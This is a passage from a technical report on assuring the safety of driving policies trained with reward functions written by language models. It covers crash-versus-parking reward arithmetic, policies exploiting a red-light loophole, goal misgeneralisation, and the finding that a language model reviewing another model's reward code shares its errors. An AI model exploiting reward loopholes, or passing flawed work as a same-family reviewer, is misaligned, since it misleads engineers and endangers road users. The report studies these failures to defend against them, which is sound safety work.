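| 100 | +80 | None, because even a certain crash scores above parking |
| 1,000 | −820 | 28 km |
| 72,000 | −71,820 | 2,000 km |
| 36,000,000 | −35,999,820 | 1,000,000 km |

The figure of 2,000 km per crash is roughly Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They could do the calculation for nine published, hand-written rewards. Seven gave a higher score for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. For the reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, for example, they estimate 501 points for the crash and 0 for staying parked. Under the other two rewards, driving and staying parked scored equally at one crash per 1.02 km and one per 0.11 km, so none of the nine set a stricter standard than the drunk driver's crash rate.

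These results depend on several assumptions. Knox and colleagues had to estimate some trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The figure of 0.11 km comes from a task that only involves crossing a junction, where distance is a poor measure of exposure to risk. But the gap between 1 km and 2,000 km is too large for these details to explain.

They also left out discounting, as the motorway calculation does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second draft's point of indifference would fall from 28 km to about 13 km, because a future crash counts for less. The team should run the calculation both without discounting and with the discount factor it uses in training.

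Under the second draft, a policy that crashes once in 28 km would score as highly as a parked car. This distance, given in the table, does not predict how often the car will crash. A policy trained under that draft might crash far less often, for instance because driving safely reduces its reward only slightly on most roads. Some other part of the safety case has to ensure that no policy with that crash rate reaches the road.

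### The case against huge penalties

A reinforcement learning engineer may object that a penalty of 36 million would ruin training. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it may quickly learn to stand still. It would then never gather the experience it needs to drive well.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and offer two remedies. Developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or they can use a lower penalty as temporary shaping, fixing the true penalty in advance, starting training with a much smaller one and raising it to the true value as the policy improves. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward describes the task, which stays the same even while the learner is bad at it. They had not tested the remedies for driving and list such a test as future work.

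A policy that crashes once per million kilometres crashes once in 100,000 trips, so training may not contain enough crashes to distinguish it from a policy that is twice as bad, whatever the penalty. With the separate cost limit that Imrie and colleagues describe, the algorithm adjusts the weight of violations during training, so the team does not have to choose a number such as 36 million. However, the algorithm still has to estimate how often violations occur.

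Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money, which would at least give the weights a justification. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel in the constructed example is worth one dollar, then 36 points equal a dollar and the penalty for a death should be about 418 million points. By comparison, the penalty of 36 million points for an average collision no longer looks excessive. The one-dollar value is invented, and an assessor would ask how the real one was chosen, but discussing that is more useful than debating whether 1,000 is a large number.

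### The same checks on machine-written rewards

Two of the driving studies print complete machine-written reward functions with their weights, so it is possible to run the same checks on them.

In the best function that Hazra and colleagues print, the reward for each step is limited to between −1 and 1. This reduces both the collision penalty of −100 and the penalty of −10 for driving below 4.5 metres per second to −1, so a crash receives the same penalty as one slow step. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A crash after 500 perfect steps returns 499, whereas standing still throughout returns −1,000. Even a crash on the first step returns −1, which is better than standing still for two steps. The order is the same with the study's discount factor of 0.99, which gives about 99 for the halfway crash and about −100 for standing still. The halfway crash also scores higher than never deploying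 the car, if that is scored as 0.

The guide word "reversed" reveals another fault in the same function. The task description specifies a speed between 9 and 10.5 metres per second. In the code as printed, the speed term is 0.24 in the middle of that range and 1.76 anywhere outside it. Because the total reward is capped at 1, a car driving at 6 metres per second receives the maximum no matter how far it is from the middle of the road or how jerkily it steers. The printed line may contain an error that was not in the original code. If the original code had the same fault, the policy achieved the best score in the study despite its speed term, and people who judged only videos of the driving could not have noticed the fault.

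The weighted sum from Han and colleagues, with 0.6 for avoiding a collision and 0.2 each for speed and lane, fares a little better. Over the 40 decisions of a test drive, the checks give:

| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Success, at a suitable speed in the right-hand lane | 40 |
| Crash halfway | about 20 |
| Standing still in the right-hand lane | about 32 |
| Never deployed | 0 |

Standing still scores above the crash, as it should, but the two score equally at one crash per two drive lengths. Standing still on a motorway is itself dangerous, so a car that never sets out is a fairer comparison, and the crash scores 20 points more than that. The paper prints this function as an example of a revision and does not identify it as the final winner.

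The collision term adds 0.6 for each step without a crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists such collision-free bonuses among the terms in use. A car that crashes halfway through an episode keeps every bonus it received before the crash, even though these bonuses look like a safety measure.

A reward can also fail by giving no credit for progress. One of the hand-written baselines that Huang and colleagues tested gives −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. It passes the crash comparison easily because progress earns nothing that could offset a collision, but it scores a parked car as highly as a completed trip.

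Two printed reward functions are too few to show whether language models write riskier rewards than people do. Both fail a comparison that seven of nine hand-written rewards also failed, and the models may have learned from published rewards like those. The fault remained despite human feedback and a good success rate, but the motorway team can check for it with a few minutes of arithmetic.

### STPA and the trained policy

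The remaining hazards depend on what the policy has learned. Analysts often study such systems with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of component failures. This suits a learned policy because the policy can cause a crash even when every component works.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They draw the control structure, meaning who or what controls the vehicle and what feedback it receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions, then for scenarios that explain why those actions might occur, and finally they derive requirements. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the constructed motorway policy and the action "brake for slower traffic", they might look like this:

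| How the action is unsafe | Motorway example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking for a stationary queue beyond a crest | No such queues in training |
| Present when harmful | Hard braking after a car cuts in, with a lorry close behind | Time-gap term, and no variable for traffic behind |
| Too early or too late | Braking starts at a one-second gap on a wet road | Threshold in the time-gap term |
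| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends as soon as the gap is back to one second | Threshold in the time-gap term |

STPA is an established method for conventional driver assistance. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) derived 47 functional safety requirements from it, alongside five safety goals. But that system had identifiable parts, whereas a learned policy's decisions are spread across one network, so analysts cannot draw its internal control structure.

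*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this situation by dividing the mission into phases instead of the controller into parts. Engineers train the policy on the whole mission, because useful behaviour may depend on all of it, and then test it on each phase separately. They add disturbances that training did not include, such as sensor noise, delayed responses and wind, and look for the conditions under which unsafe actions appear. They use the findings either to limit where the system may operate or to change the reward and the training scenarios, and then repeat the cycle.

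They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that has to fly through a forest. It must keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, they tested how well it flew around a single tree, over 20 flights in still air. All 20 succeeded. With a cluster of three trees the success rate was 90%. Wind had a much larger effect:

| Wind speed | Success rate around one tree |
|---|---|
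| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The analysis traced the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. It also found that the drone had come closer than 0.25 metres to the tree on some of the successful flights in still air. A success rate alone would not have shown this, just as a collision count would not show that a motorway policy makes a car follow the vehicle ahead too closely.

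To fix the wind problem, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind speeds, because the original training had contained too little disturbance. To fix the distance problem, they added a penalty to the reward. Guide words and arithmetic could not have found the wind problem, because it did not lie in the reward function. The method's main contribution to the motorway project is that it can find such problems. When the constructed policy follows too closely in rain, the team must find out whether the reward failed to penalise this or whether the policy rarely met rain in training. Testing the car-following phase on wet and dry roads can help to tell which.

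There is little evidence that the full cycle works. The paper does not report results for the retrained drone, so it shows that the analysis finds problems but not that the remedies fix them. Twenty successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The paper nevertheless concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, where its measured failure rate was 5%. An automotive assessor would not accept a limit set this way.

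Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Experts have to choose the phases by hand. The tests show which conditions correlate with failures but do not explain the network's decisions, and they can miss rare failures. Any error in the simulator also carries over into the analysis.

Adding penalties can also conflict with the sanity checks, because adding one after a bad test is trial-and-error reward design, and a penalty for distance is shaping. Knox and colleagues allow such changes if the designer uses them to measure outcomes better or keeps the shaping separate from the true reward. The motorway team should reapply the guide words and redo the arithmetic after every change to the reward, even one prompted by a safety analysis, because an added penalty for short gaps could, for instance, make hard braking in front of a lorry more attractive.

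### Assigning findings to the standards

The three passes produce a mixed list of findings, and the team has to decide which standard governs each one. For the constructed project, the list might look like this:

| Finding | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty has the wrong sign | ISO 26262 | The code departs from its design |
| Penalty of 1,000 accepts a crash every 28 km | ISO 21448 | The code matches the design, and the design is inadequate |
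| Time-gap term ignores wet roads | ISO 21448 | Insufficiency of specification |
| Policy brakes late in rain although the reward penalises it | ISO 21448 | Performance insufficiency |
| Policy swerves when a radar fails | ISO 26262 | The hazard starts with a malfunction |
| Language model often returns faulty code | ISO 26262, Part 8 | Confidence in a software tool |

This allocation is an interpretation, since neither standard was written for reward functions. It also depends on having a written design. REvolve's limit of −1 per step overrides the collision penalty of −100 in the same function. A reviewer could call that a coding error, but without a record of how heavy the penalty should be, another could call it a poor specification. If a team records the intended ranking of a few drives before generating the reward function, the allocation will be much easier.

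The ASIL scheme does not fit individual reward terms. An ASIL is based on ratings of an event on the road, and a reward term is not an event. A term also cannot inherit an ASIL from a requirement, because it does not fulfil one. In Qi and colleagues' vocabulary, it is at most the source of a latent hazard. ISO 21448, which covers most of the findings, also does not use ASILs for functional insufficiencies.

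The team can still use the levels to set priorities by marking each term with the most serious hazard it could contribute to. It should take that hazard from the guide-word table, because the trace links can be misleading. Lane centring, for example, has no link to any safety requirement, so the links alone would put it at the bottom of the list. But in the guide-word table, this term keeps the car from moving away from a stopped vehicle, where somebody may be changing a wheel. If a malfunction caused that behaviour, plausible ratings of S3, E3 and C3 would give ASIL C. Because the reward function has only ten lines of code and so many interactions between them, the simplest policy is to review all of it with the rigour required for its most serious hazard, which in this project is rated ASIL D.

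## Reviewing the reward function independently

Engineers who wrote the prompt for a reward function tend to see what they intended when they read the resulting code. ISO 26262 requires people other than the developers to check the safety work. Its independence rules concern people and departments, which leaves a gap for a machine-written reward because two separate departments can rely on the same language model.

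### Confirmation measures and independence levels

Part 2 of the standard calls these checks confirmation measures. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* explains the three kinds. In a confirmation review, a reviewer checks whether a key work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, is correct, complete and consistent with the standard. In a functional safety audit, an auditor checks whether the team followed its planned processes. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor uses the results of both to judge whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. Simple projects can combine all three.

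The standard grades the independence of the person who does the checking:

| Level | Who may carry out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but if it takes place, a different person must do it |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

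A higher ASIL demands more independence. The constructed motorway policy has a safety goal at ASIL D, so its team should plan for I3.

Reward functions are not among the work products that need a confirmation review. For software, the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, lists those work products as the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case. If the reward specification counts as a design specification, reading it line by line is an ordinary verification review, and the assessor uses the report. ISO made the confirmation measures more "objective oriented" in 2018, which helps because an assessor can ask whether a review achieved its objective even where no clause mentions rewards.

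For the motorway project, the roles could be:

| Task | Who could do it | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Verification review | Reinforcement learning engineer from another team | Reward specification |
| Confirmation review | Safety engineer from another department | Guide-word table, safety case |
| Functional safety audit | Quality auditor from another department | Generation record, change control, dates of the requirements |
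| Functional safety assessment | Outside assessor, with a reinforcement learning specialist | All of the above and the policy's test results |

It can be hard to find a reviewer who is both competent and independent. In a small company, everyone who understands reinforcement learning may work on the same team, while an outside safety assessor may not notice that a new discount factor changes how the car overtakes. Pairing the assessor with an outside specialist solves this, though it is expensive. Both should start early, because under the standard the assessment should be planned by the start of system-level development, when the assessor can still object to the plan for generating the reward.

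### What reading can establish

Reading the ten-line reward function takes minutes and can reveal faults in situations nobody simulated. The reviewer should start with units. The motorway reward divides the speed by 100, which is right if the simulator supplies km/h. If it supplies metres per second, a step at the speed limit earns 0.28 instead of 1, and every penalty becomes more than three times as heavy relative to the reward for progress. The code looks the same either way, so the reviewer also has to check the simulator's documentation.

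Special values, such as the time gap when there is no vehicle ahead, are easier to overlook. If the simulator reports this gap as 0, the reward subtracts 1 at every step on an empty road, and training favours a policy that finds a vehicle to follow. The speed term also has no upper limit. With a discount factor of 1, speeding does not increase the return over a 10 km trip, but with a factor of 0.99 the return is about 122 at 130 km/h, compared with 97 at the legal limit.

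The reviewer can check the signs of the penalties, compare the terms with the safety requirements to find missing outcomes, and use the guide words and sanity checks to look for exploitable terms. The reviewer can also check what happens to the reward after the function returns it, because training software often rescales or clips rewards, which can have the same effect as the limit in REvolve's printed function.

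A reviewer who has read the reward function can sign the statement "I found no pair of drives that this reward ranks contrary to the safety requirements". Reading the function cannot show what the policy will learn, or whether a collision penalty of 1,000 is high enough, so the claim "A policy trained on this reward will keep a safe distance" needs tests.

### Shared error

Suppose the team uses one language model to write the reward, the measure of success and the test scenarios, and the model interprets "safe" as "without collisions". It writes a collision penalty, a measure that counts collisions, and tests on dry roads, where a one-second gap to the car ahead is usually enough to avoid a collision. The policy passes, but the three documents are consistent only because they share the same interpretation of "safe".

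LEARN-Opt comes close to this arrangement. Its main innovation, according to Cardenoso and Caarls, is that it works without any human definition of success. In a safety case, leaving out that definition removes the independent standard that the reward should have to meet.

This problem predates language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail on different inputs, which would let a majority vote hide their faults. Working alone, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for the same anti-missile task. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures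 were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, and 48 of the 69 configurations produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number of joint failures in each of the three programming languages, so voting apparently removed the individual mistakes but left a shared one.

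Language models share errors in other tasks too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%. The errors of more accurate models were more alike. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. In forecasting, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

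*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to reward code. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. On average, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 72% on edge cases. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. A team that asks the model that wrote the reward function to act as a sceptical reviewer should therefore not expect an independent opinion. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) likewise expected little benefit from minor differences in how human programmers work.

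None of these experiments involved reward functions. Contest problems have one correct behaviour, whereas a requirement such as "fast, safe and smooth" can be read in many ways. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so shared misreadings may be even more common in reward design.

### How much a different model helps

A team could use a model from another company as the checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the benefit. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false statements, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false statement with probability

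p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In a test of 15 open models on true-or-false claims, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the models' verdicts were read from their internal activations. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The table applies the formula to invented error rates, with the two measured correlations.

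| Constructed pair of models | Both accept a false statement |
|---|---|
| Independent, each wrong on 10% | 1.0% |
| Different families, each wrong on 10% | 3.3% |
| Same family, each wrong on 10% | 4.2% |
| Same family, checker wrong on only 5% | 2.9% |

A more accurate checker from the same model family does slightly better here than a less accurate one from a different family. Using a different family makes some difference, but it is a weak basis for claiming that the review is independent.

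### Studies of generated driving code

Two studies by researchers at Volvo Cars and Swedish universities show what automatic checks can catch before people read generated code. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) asked GPT-4 and five open models to write control code for four driving functions. Each model made 20 attempts per function, and an attempt succeeded only if the code passed all the simulated tests for that function.

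| Function | GPT-4 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Change lane if a vehicle is in the same lane | 18 of 20 | At most 2 of 20 |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle ahead | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Change lane to avoid an imminent collision | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On the two harder functions, 3 of GPT-4's 40 programs did not run, 7 passed, and the other 30 ran but failed the tests. Some of these had a badly chosen threshold for safe distance or time to collision, so the car changed lanes too late. Such a threshold resembles a badly chosen reward weight, because the number looks plausible and the code around it is correct.

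The open models made cruder mistakes. Some programs put the car into reverse when the task was to brake, or changed two lanes instead of one and left the road. Others assumed that the first car in a list was the vehicle ahead. Most models produced code that divided by the relative speed of two cars without checking whether it was zero. People make such mistakes too. For example, the human-written description of the braking function gives the speed threshold in m/s², a unit of acceleration.

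In a companion study, *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) gave the test report back to the model and had it correct its code once. Of 40 versions of GPT-4's collision-avoidance code, two passed all seven tests, one of them after correction. Six corrections made the code worse, so that it failed to run in some or all of the tests. The correction prompt described the test scenarios, so a pass after correction is weaker evidence than a pass on tests the model had not seen.

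GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 was the strongest model in these experiments, so its failure rates are out of date. In the 2026 experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 accepted programs never failed in a million tests. The list of faults is still a useful guide for reviewers.

The order of work also needs adapting for reward functions. One full cycle of generating, simulating and correcting control code took under three minutes, but a reward function has no effect on driving in a simulator until somebody trains a policy on it, which took about 50 hours per policy in REvolve. A quick substitute is to run the reward function on recorded drives and special cases, such as an empty road, before asking people to read it.

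### How well people find faults

Nobody appears to have measured how well people find faults in reward code, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check, seven score crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked, so their designers either missed this or accepted it.

The evidence on other generated code is limited and mixed. Nouri, Andersson and colleagues cite a 2022 user study in which participants "often failed to understand and assess the correctness of the generated code". Three of the 11 industry experts they interviewed disagreed, and one of them found generated code easier to understand than code written by people. Both views may be right, since tidy code with confidently worded comments is easy to follow, which can lead reviewers to trust it too readily.

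Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because it is usually right, could become a bigger problem as models improve. A reviewer who has approved 50 good reward functions will probably read the next one less carefully. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues propose mixing failed code into the review to see whether people reject it. In *AI-enabled DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri (2025) shows a pool of failed software reserved for such examinations. They do not report trying this.

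The motorway team can draw the planted faults from the rejected candidates in its generation record. If a reviewer finds seven of ten planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could be between about 35% and 93%. The result is also weak evidence of how well the reviewer detects real faults that are harder to spot than the planted ones. Even so, it is better evidence of a careful review than a signature alone.

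### Language models as reviewers

A language model can apply every guide word to every reward term in minutes and repeat the review after each change. Engineers do not have to trust its findings because they can test them. If the model reports that a trip at 130 km/h scores higher than a legal one, an engineer can run the reward function on both trips. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of this review but do not eliminate it. In the constructed same-family pair with equal error rates, the checker would still object to 58% of the false statements that the first model accepts.

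When the reviewing model finds no defects, the reward function may be sound, or the reviewer may share a misreading with the model that wrote it. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. Di Miscio and Saracino warn that missed defects can make human reviewers complacent. They would tune an AI reviewer to raise too many alarms, on the principle that "Nuisance is cheaper than silence". That seems right for a ten-line function, where each alarm takes minutes to check, although a long list of false alarms can teach people to ignore the tool.

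Their main argument for AI review is scale. A vehicle operating system has thousands of documents and tens of millions of pairs to compare, far more than people can handle. This argument doesn't apply to the motorway reward, which people can read in full. The language model should therefore be an additional reviewer. The team can use everything it finds, but its approval should not count as evidence in the safety case, and its review cannot satisfy any of the levels from I0 to I3. The human reviewer should finish a first reading before seeing the model's comments.

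Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test of the reviewing model that takes little effort and needs no answer key. The team asks the model separately whether a statement is true and whether its opposite is true, for example "The requirements cover wet roads" and "The requirements do not cover wet roads". If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. In their experiments, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes. The test misses errors where the model is consistent, accepting a false statement and rejecting its opposite.

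### A review checklist

The checklist below is a proposal based on this evidence and the earlier analyses. Before opening the code, the reviewer reads the safety requirements and writes down how a few pairs of drives should rank. The reviewer reads the prompt and the model's explanation last, because they could pass on the author's misreading of the requirements.

| Check | Reject the reward function if |
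|---|---|
| Authorship | One model wrote the reward and also the only success measure or the only tests |
| Ranking of drives | It scores an unsafe drive above a safe one |
| Units, signs and special values | Any permitted input gives an error, a wrong sign or a wrong scale |
| Value that reaches the training algorithm | Clipping or rescaling cancels a safety penalty |
| Accepted risk | Driving scores above parking at a crash rate higher than the acceptance criterion allows |
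| Safety requirements | One has no reward term and no recorded reason for leaving it out |
| Generation record | The reviewed code differs from the code used in training, or nobody can tell |
| Findings from people and models | Any safety-related finding has no answer from a named person |

If the reviewer misses an obvious planted fault, someone else should repeat the review.

Most published driving rewards, including the hand-written ones, would fail the checks in the table if they were applied strictly. The team could therefore allow exceptions to the ranking and accepted-risk checks if it names another measure that controls the hazard and the assessor accepts that measure. An example is a runtime safeguard that enforces a longer gap in rain. The team should not allow exceptions for a wrong unit or a missing record, because both are easy to fix.

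The second draft of the motorway reward fails three checks. It scores the short gap on a wet road higher than a safe gap with one lane change, it treats a crash every 28 km as acceptable, and it has no term for vehicles stopped on the hard shoulder. The team may still train an experimental policy on it to find out how much these faults affect the driving, but it needs to revise the reward or have exceptions accepted before that policy can go into a customer's car.

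## Testing the trained driving policy

The safety case needs tests of the policy itself, because a reward function that passed every check could still produce a policy that crashes. A policy trained on the second draft of the motorway reward could also turn out to be safe despite the faults found in the review. The tests have to account for how the team selected the policy and for any safeguard that corrects it on the road.

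### The gap between reward and behaviour

Training may stop too early. Anvar and colleagues trained a motorway policy with the simulator's own reward and no language model. After 20,000 training steps it finished 63% of test drives without a collision, and after 50,000 steps it finished 89%. It also drove more slowly and changed lanes half as often, although the reward was the same. They used a single random seed, but the success rate also rose in the two other settings they tested.

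More training does not always fix a policy's remaining failures. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a policy that had already trained on 100 billion simulated steps of self-play, in which one policy controls many cars and learns from driving among copies of itself. The policy had mastered common situations early, and further training mostly repeated the remaining failures. Most of these were timeouts in which the car kept waiting for a gap.

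A policy can also learn a goal that matches the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose every stationary vehicle in the constructed project's training scenarios is on the hard shoulder. A policy that ignores stationary vehicles then scores as well as one that would stop for them. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the reward function, because it penalises hitting a stationary car in the lane as heavily as any other collision.

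Driving experiments show how far performance can fall in unfamiliar surroundings, though they do not isolate the surroundings as the cause. Huang and colleagues trained policies in one CARLA town and tested them on new routes there and in four other towns.

| Source of the reward | Success in the training town | Average success in four unseen towns | Average collision speed in unseen towns |
|---|---|---|---|
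| ChatScene, designed by experts | 40% | 14.3% | 10.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL, an earlier live-scoring system | 40% | 6.8% | 11.0 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL, their new system | 57% | 5.8% | 4.9 km/h |

The system with the highest success rate in the training town had the lowest elsewhere, although its collisions were the mildest. Policies were also retrained with REvolve's generated rewards, this time among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. At the end of training, 77% of episodes under one reward and 93% under the other included a collision. The rate was 82% under the expert-designed ChatScene reward, so machine authorship alone does not explain the high collision rates.

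Simulator errors are another cause. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used reward terms close to those of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. On CARLA's test routes, Gigaflow achieved a driving score of 93 out of 100, while their two policies achieved 30 and 29. Their networks were about ten times smaller and learned on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The reward was therefore not the only possible difference between the systems, and the policies' failures are more informative than their scores.

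Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84% came from a mismatch between the training simulator and CARLA. In training, a car broke the rule if it touched the stop line on red, whereas CARLA also counts a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which the line did not cover. As far as they know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy rarely ran a red light. Policies trained with similar rewards can evidently differ in whether they exploit a loophole.

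Their early policies also took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. Later policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the training varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without giving the policy the values. A review of the reward function would not have found either problem.

A flawed reward can also produce acceptable behaviour. Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty from three reward functions and trained new policies. The share of training episodes with a vehicle collision went from 82% to 81% for ChatScene, from 41% to 17% for VLM-RL and from 19% to 23% for DriveVLM-RL. A likely reason that vehicle collisions did not rise much is that they still ended the episode, so the policy lost all later rewards, as in the constructed motorway example. Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists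 and motorcyclists did not end the episode, and 27% to 34% of recent episodes included at least one. The experiment cannot rule out that removing the penalty had a large effect on these collisions.

### From scenario tests to the road

The first tests come from the hazard analysis. For each finding, the team writes a scenario that would expose the fault and a pass criterion.

| Finding about the constructed reward | Test scenario | Pass criterion |
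|---|---|---|
| Time-gap term ignores wet roads | Vehicle ahead brakes hard on a wet road | No collision, and a gap under two seconds recovers within five |
| No term for stopped vehicles | Car on the hard shoulder with a person beside it | Policy gives the required room |
| Lane centring penalises stopping on the shoulder | Tyre fails at 100 km/h | Car stops outside the traffic lanes |
| Time-gap term may cause hard braking | Car cuts in while a lorry follows closely | No collision in front or behind |

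The pass criteria have to come from the safety requirements rather than the reward function, which allows a one-second gap on a wet road. The team also varies each scenario. For the wet-road test, five values each for speed, starting gap, road wetness and braking strength give 625 versions. The team can find further variations by using RL-STPA's method of testing each phase of a drive under disturbances.

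Under ISO 21448, developers should also search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. One way is to alter recorded drives. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes changing the car's approach speed, shifting the timing of crossing traffic, or adding a vehicle that blocks the view at a critical moment. Developers can also change how the other drivers behave. Wei and colleagues tested their policy in eight kinds of traffic, ranging from cars that follow simple rules to recorded human drives.

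The team needs some idea of when to stop searching. Suppose the search has produced 200 hazardous events, and six types of event have each occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for unseen categories, gives a chance of about 6/200, or 3%, that the next event will be of a new type. This estimate covers only events that the search can produce, so it excludes hazards from lost cargo if the simulator contains no lost cargo.

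The type of simulation needed depends on the claim being tested. Replaying recorded sensor data is enough to check whether a car brakes for no reason, and Topan and colleagues note that it requires far fewer resources than full simulation. Replay is unsuitable for testing lane changes because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. Those tests need closed-loop simulation, where other vehicles respond to what the policy does.

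The simulator also needs testing. In a log-to-sim check, engineers rerun a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle, software version and sensor inputs. Any difference between the two runs measures the simulator's error. Topan and colleagues want developers to repeat this check throughout a project and account for the error in the safety argument. Their requirements for credible simulation draw partly on UN vehicle regulations. Developers must state the intended use, control the data and software, check the code, compare results with physical measurements, and judge whether the simulator suits the particular claim.

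For the motorway policy, the comparison between simulator and track would start with braking. If the simulated car decelerates at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it stops from 100 km/h in 77 metres. If the real car decelerates at only 4 m/s² on the track, it needs 96 metres. The 19-metre difference is about two-thirds of the distance the car travels in one second at that speed, so the team would have to correct the simulator and repeat every wet-road test. Track tests, which use soft dummy vehicles in place of real traffic, also show whether the computer, brakes and runtime safeguard work together in time.

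Road tests come last and are meant to find situations the earlier tests left out. They usually begin with a safety driver, who may take over before a mistake has any consequences. The team should replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the policy would have done. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that some situations are revealed only by driving without a human, because simulation and human supervision can hide them. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it has more such miles than almost anyone, but Sisask and colleagues' red-light result suggests the same.

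### The mileage arithmetic

Scenario tests show how the policy handles chosen situations. To estimate how often it crashes in ordinary driving, the team needs a distance. If a policy crashes on average once every K kilometres, and crashes occur independently, the chance that it completes D kilometres without one is

e^(−D/K)

When K is one million and D is three million, this chance is 5%. Three million crash-free kilometres therefore support the claim that the crash rate is below one per million kilometres, at 95% confidence. In general, the test must cover three times the target distance without a failure. For the constructed policy, this means 300,000 trips. Twenty cars that each drive ten hours a day at 100 km/h would take 150 days to cover the distance.

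A policy that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test, and even a much better one often will.

| True crash rate | Chance of 3 million km without a crash |
|---|---|
| One per 500,000 km | 0.2% |
| One per million km | 5% |
| One per 3 million km | 37% |
| One per 10 million km | 74% |

The team could plan from the start to accept one crash, but it would then have to drive about 4.7 million kilometres. Deciding to continue only after seeing the first crash would weaken the result by giving an unsafe policy another chance to pass.

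The required test distance also depends on which human crash rate the policy is compared with. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Showing that the policy matches the national rate would take 2.4 million crash-free kilometres, while the San Francisco rate would take about 74,000. The San Francisco rate cannot be used for a motorway policy, because city streets produce many minor collisions that motorways do not.

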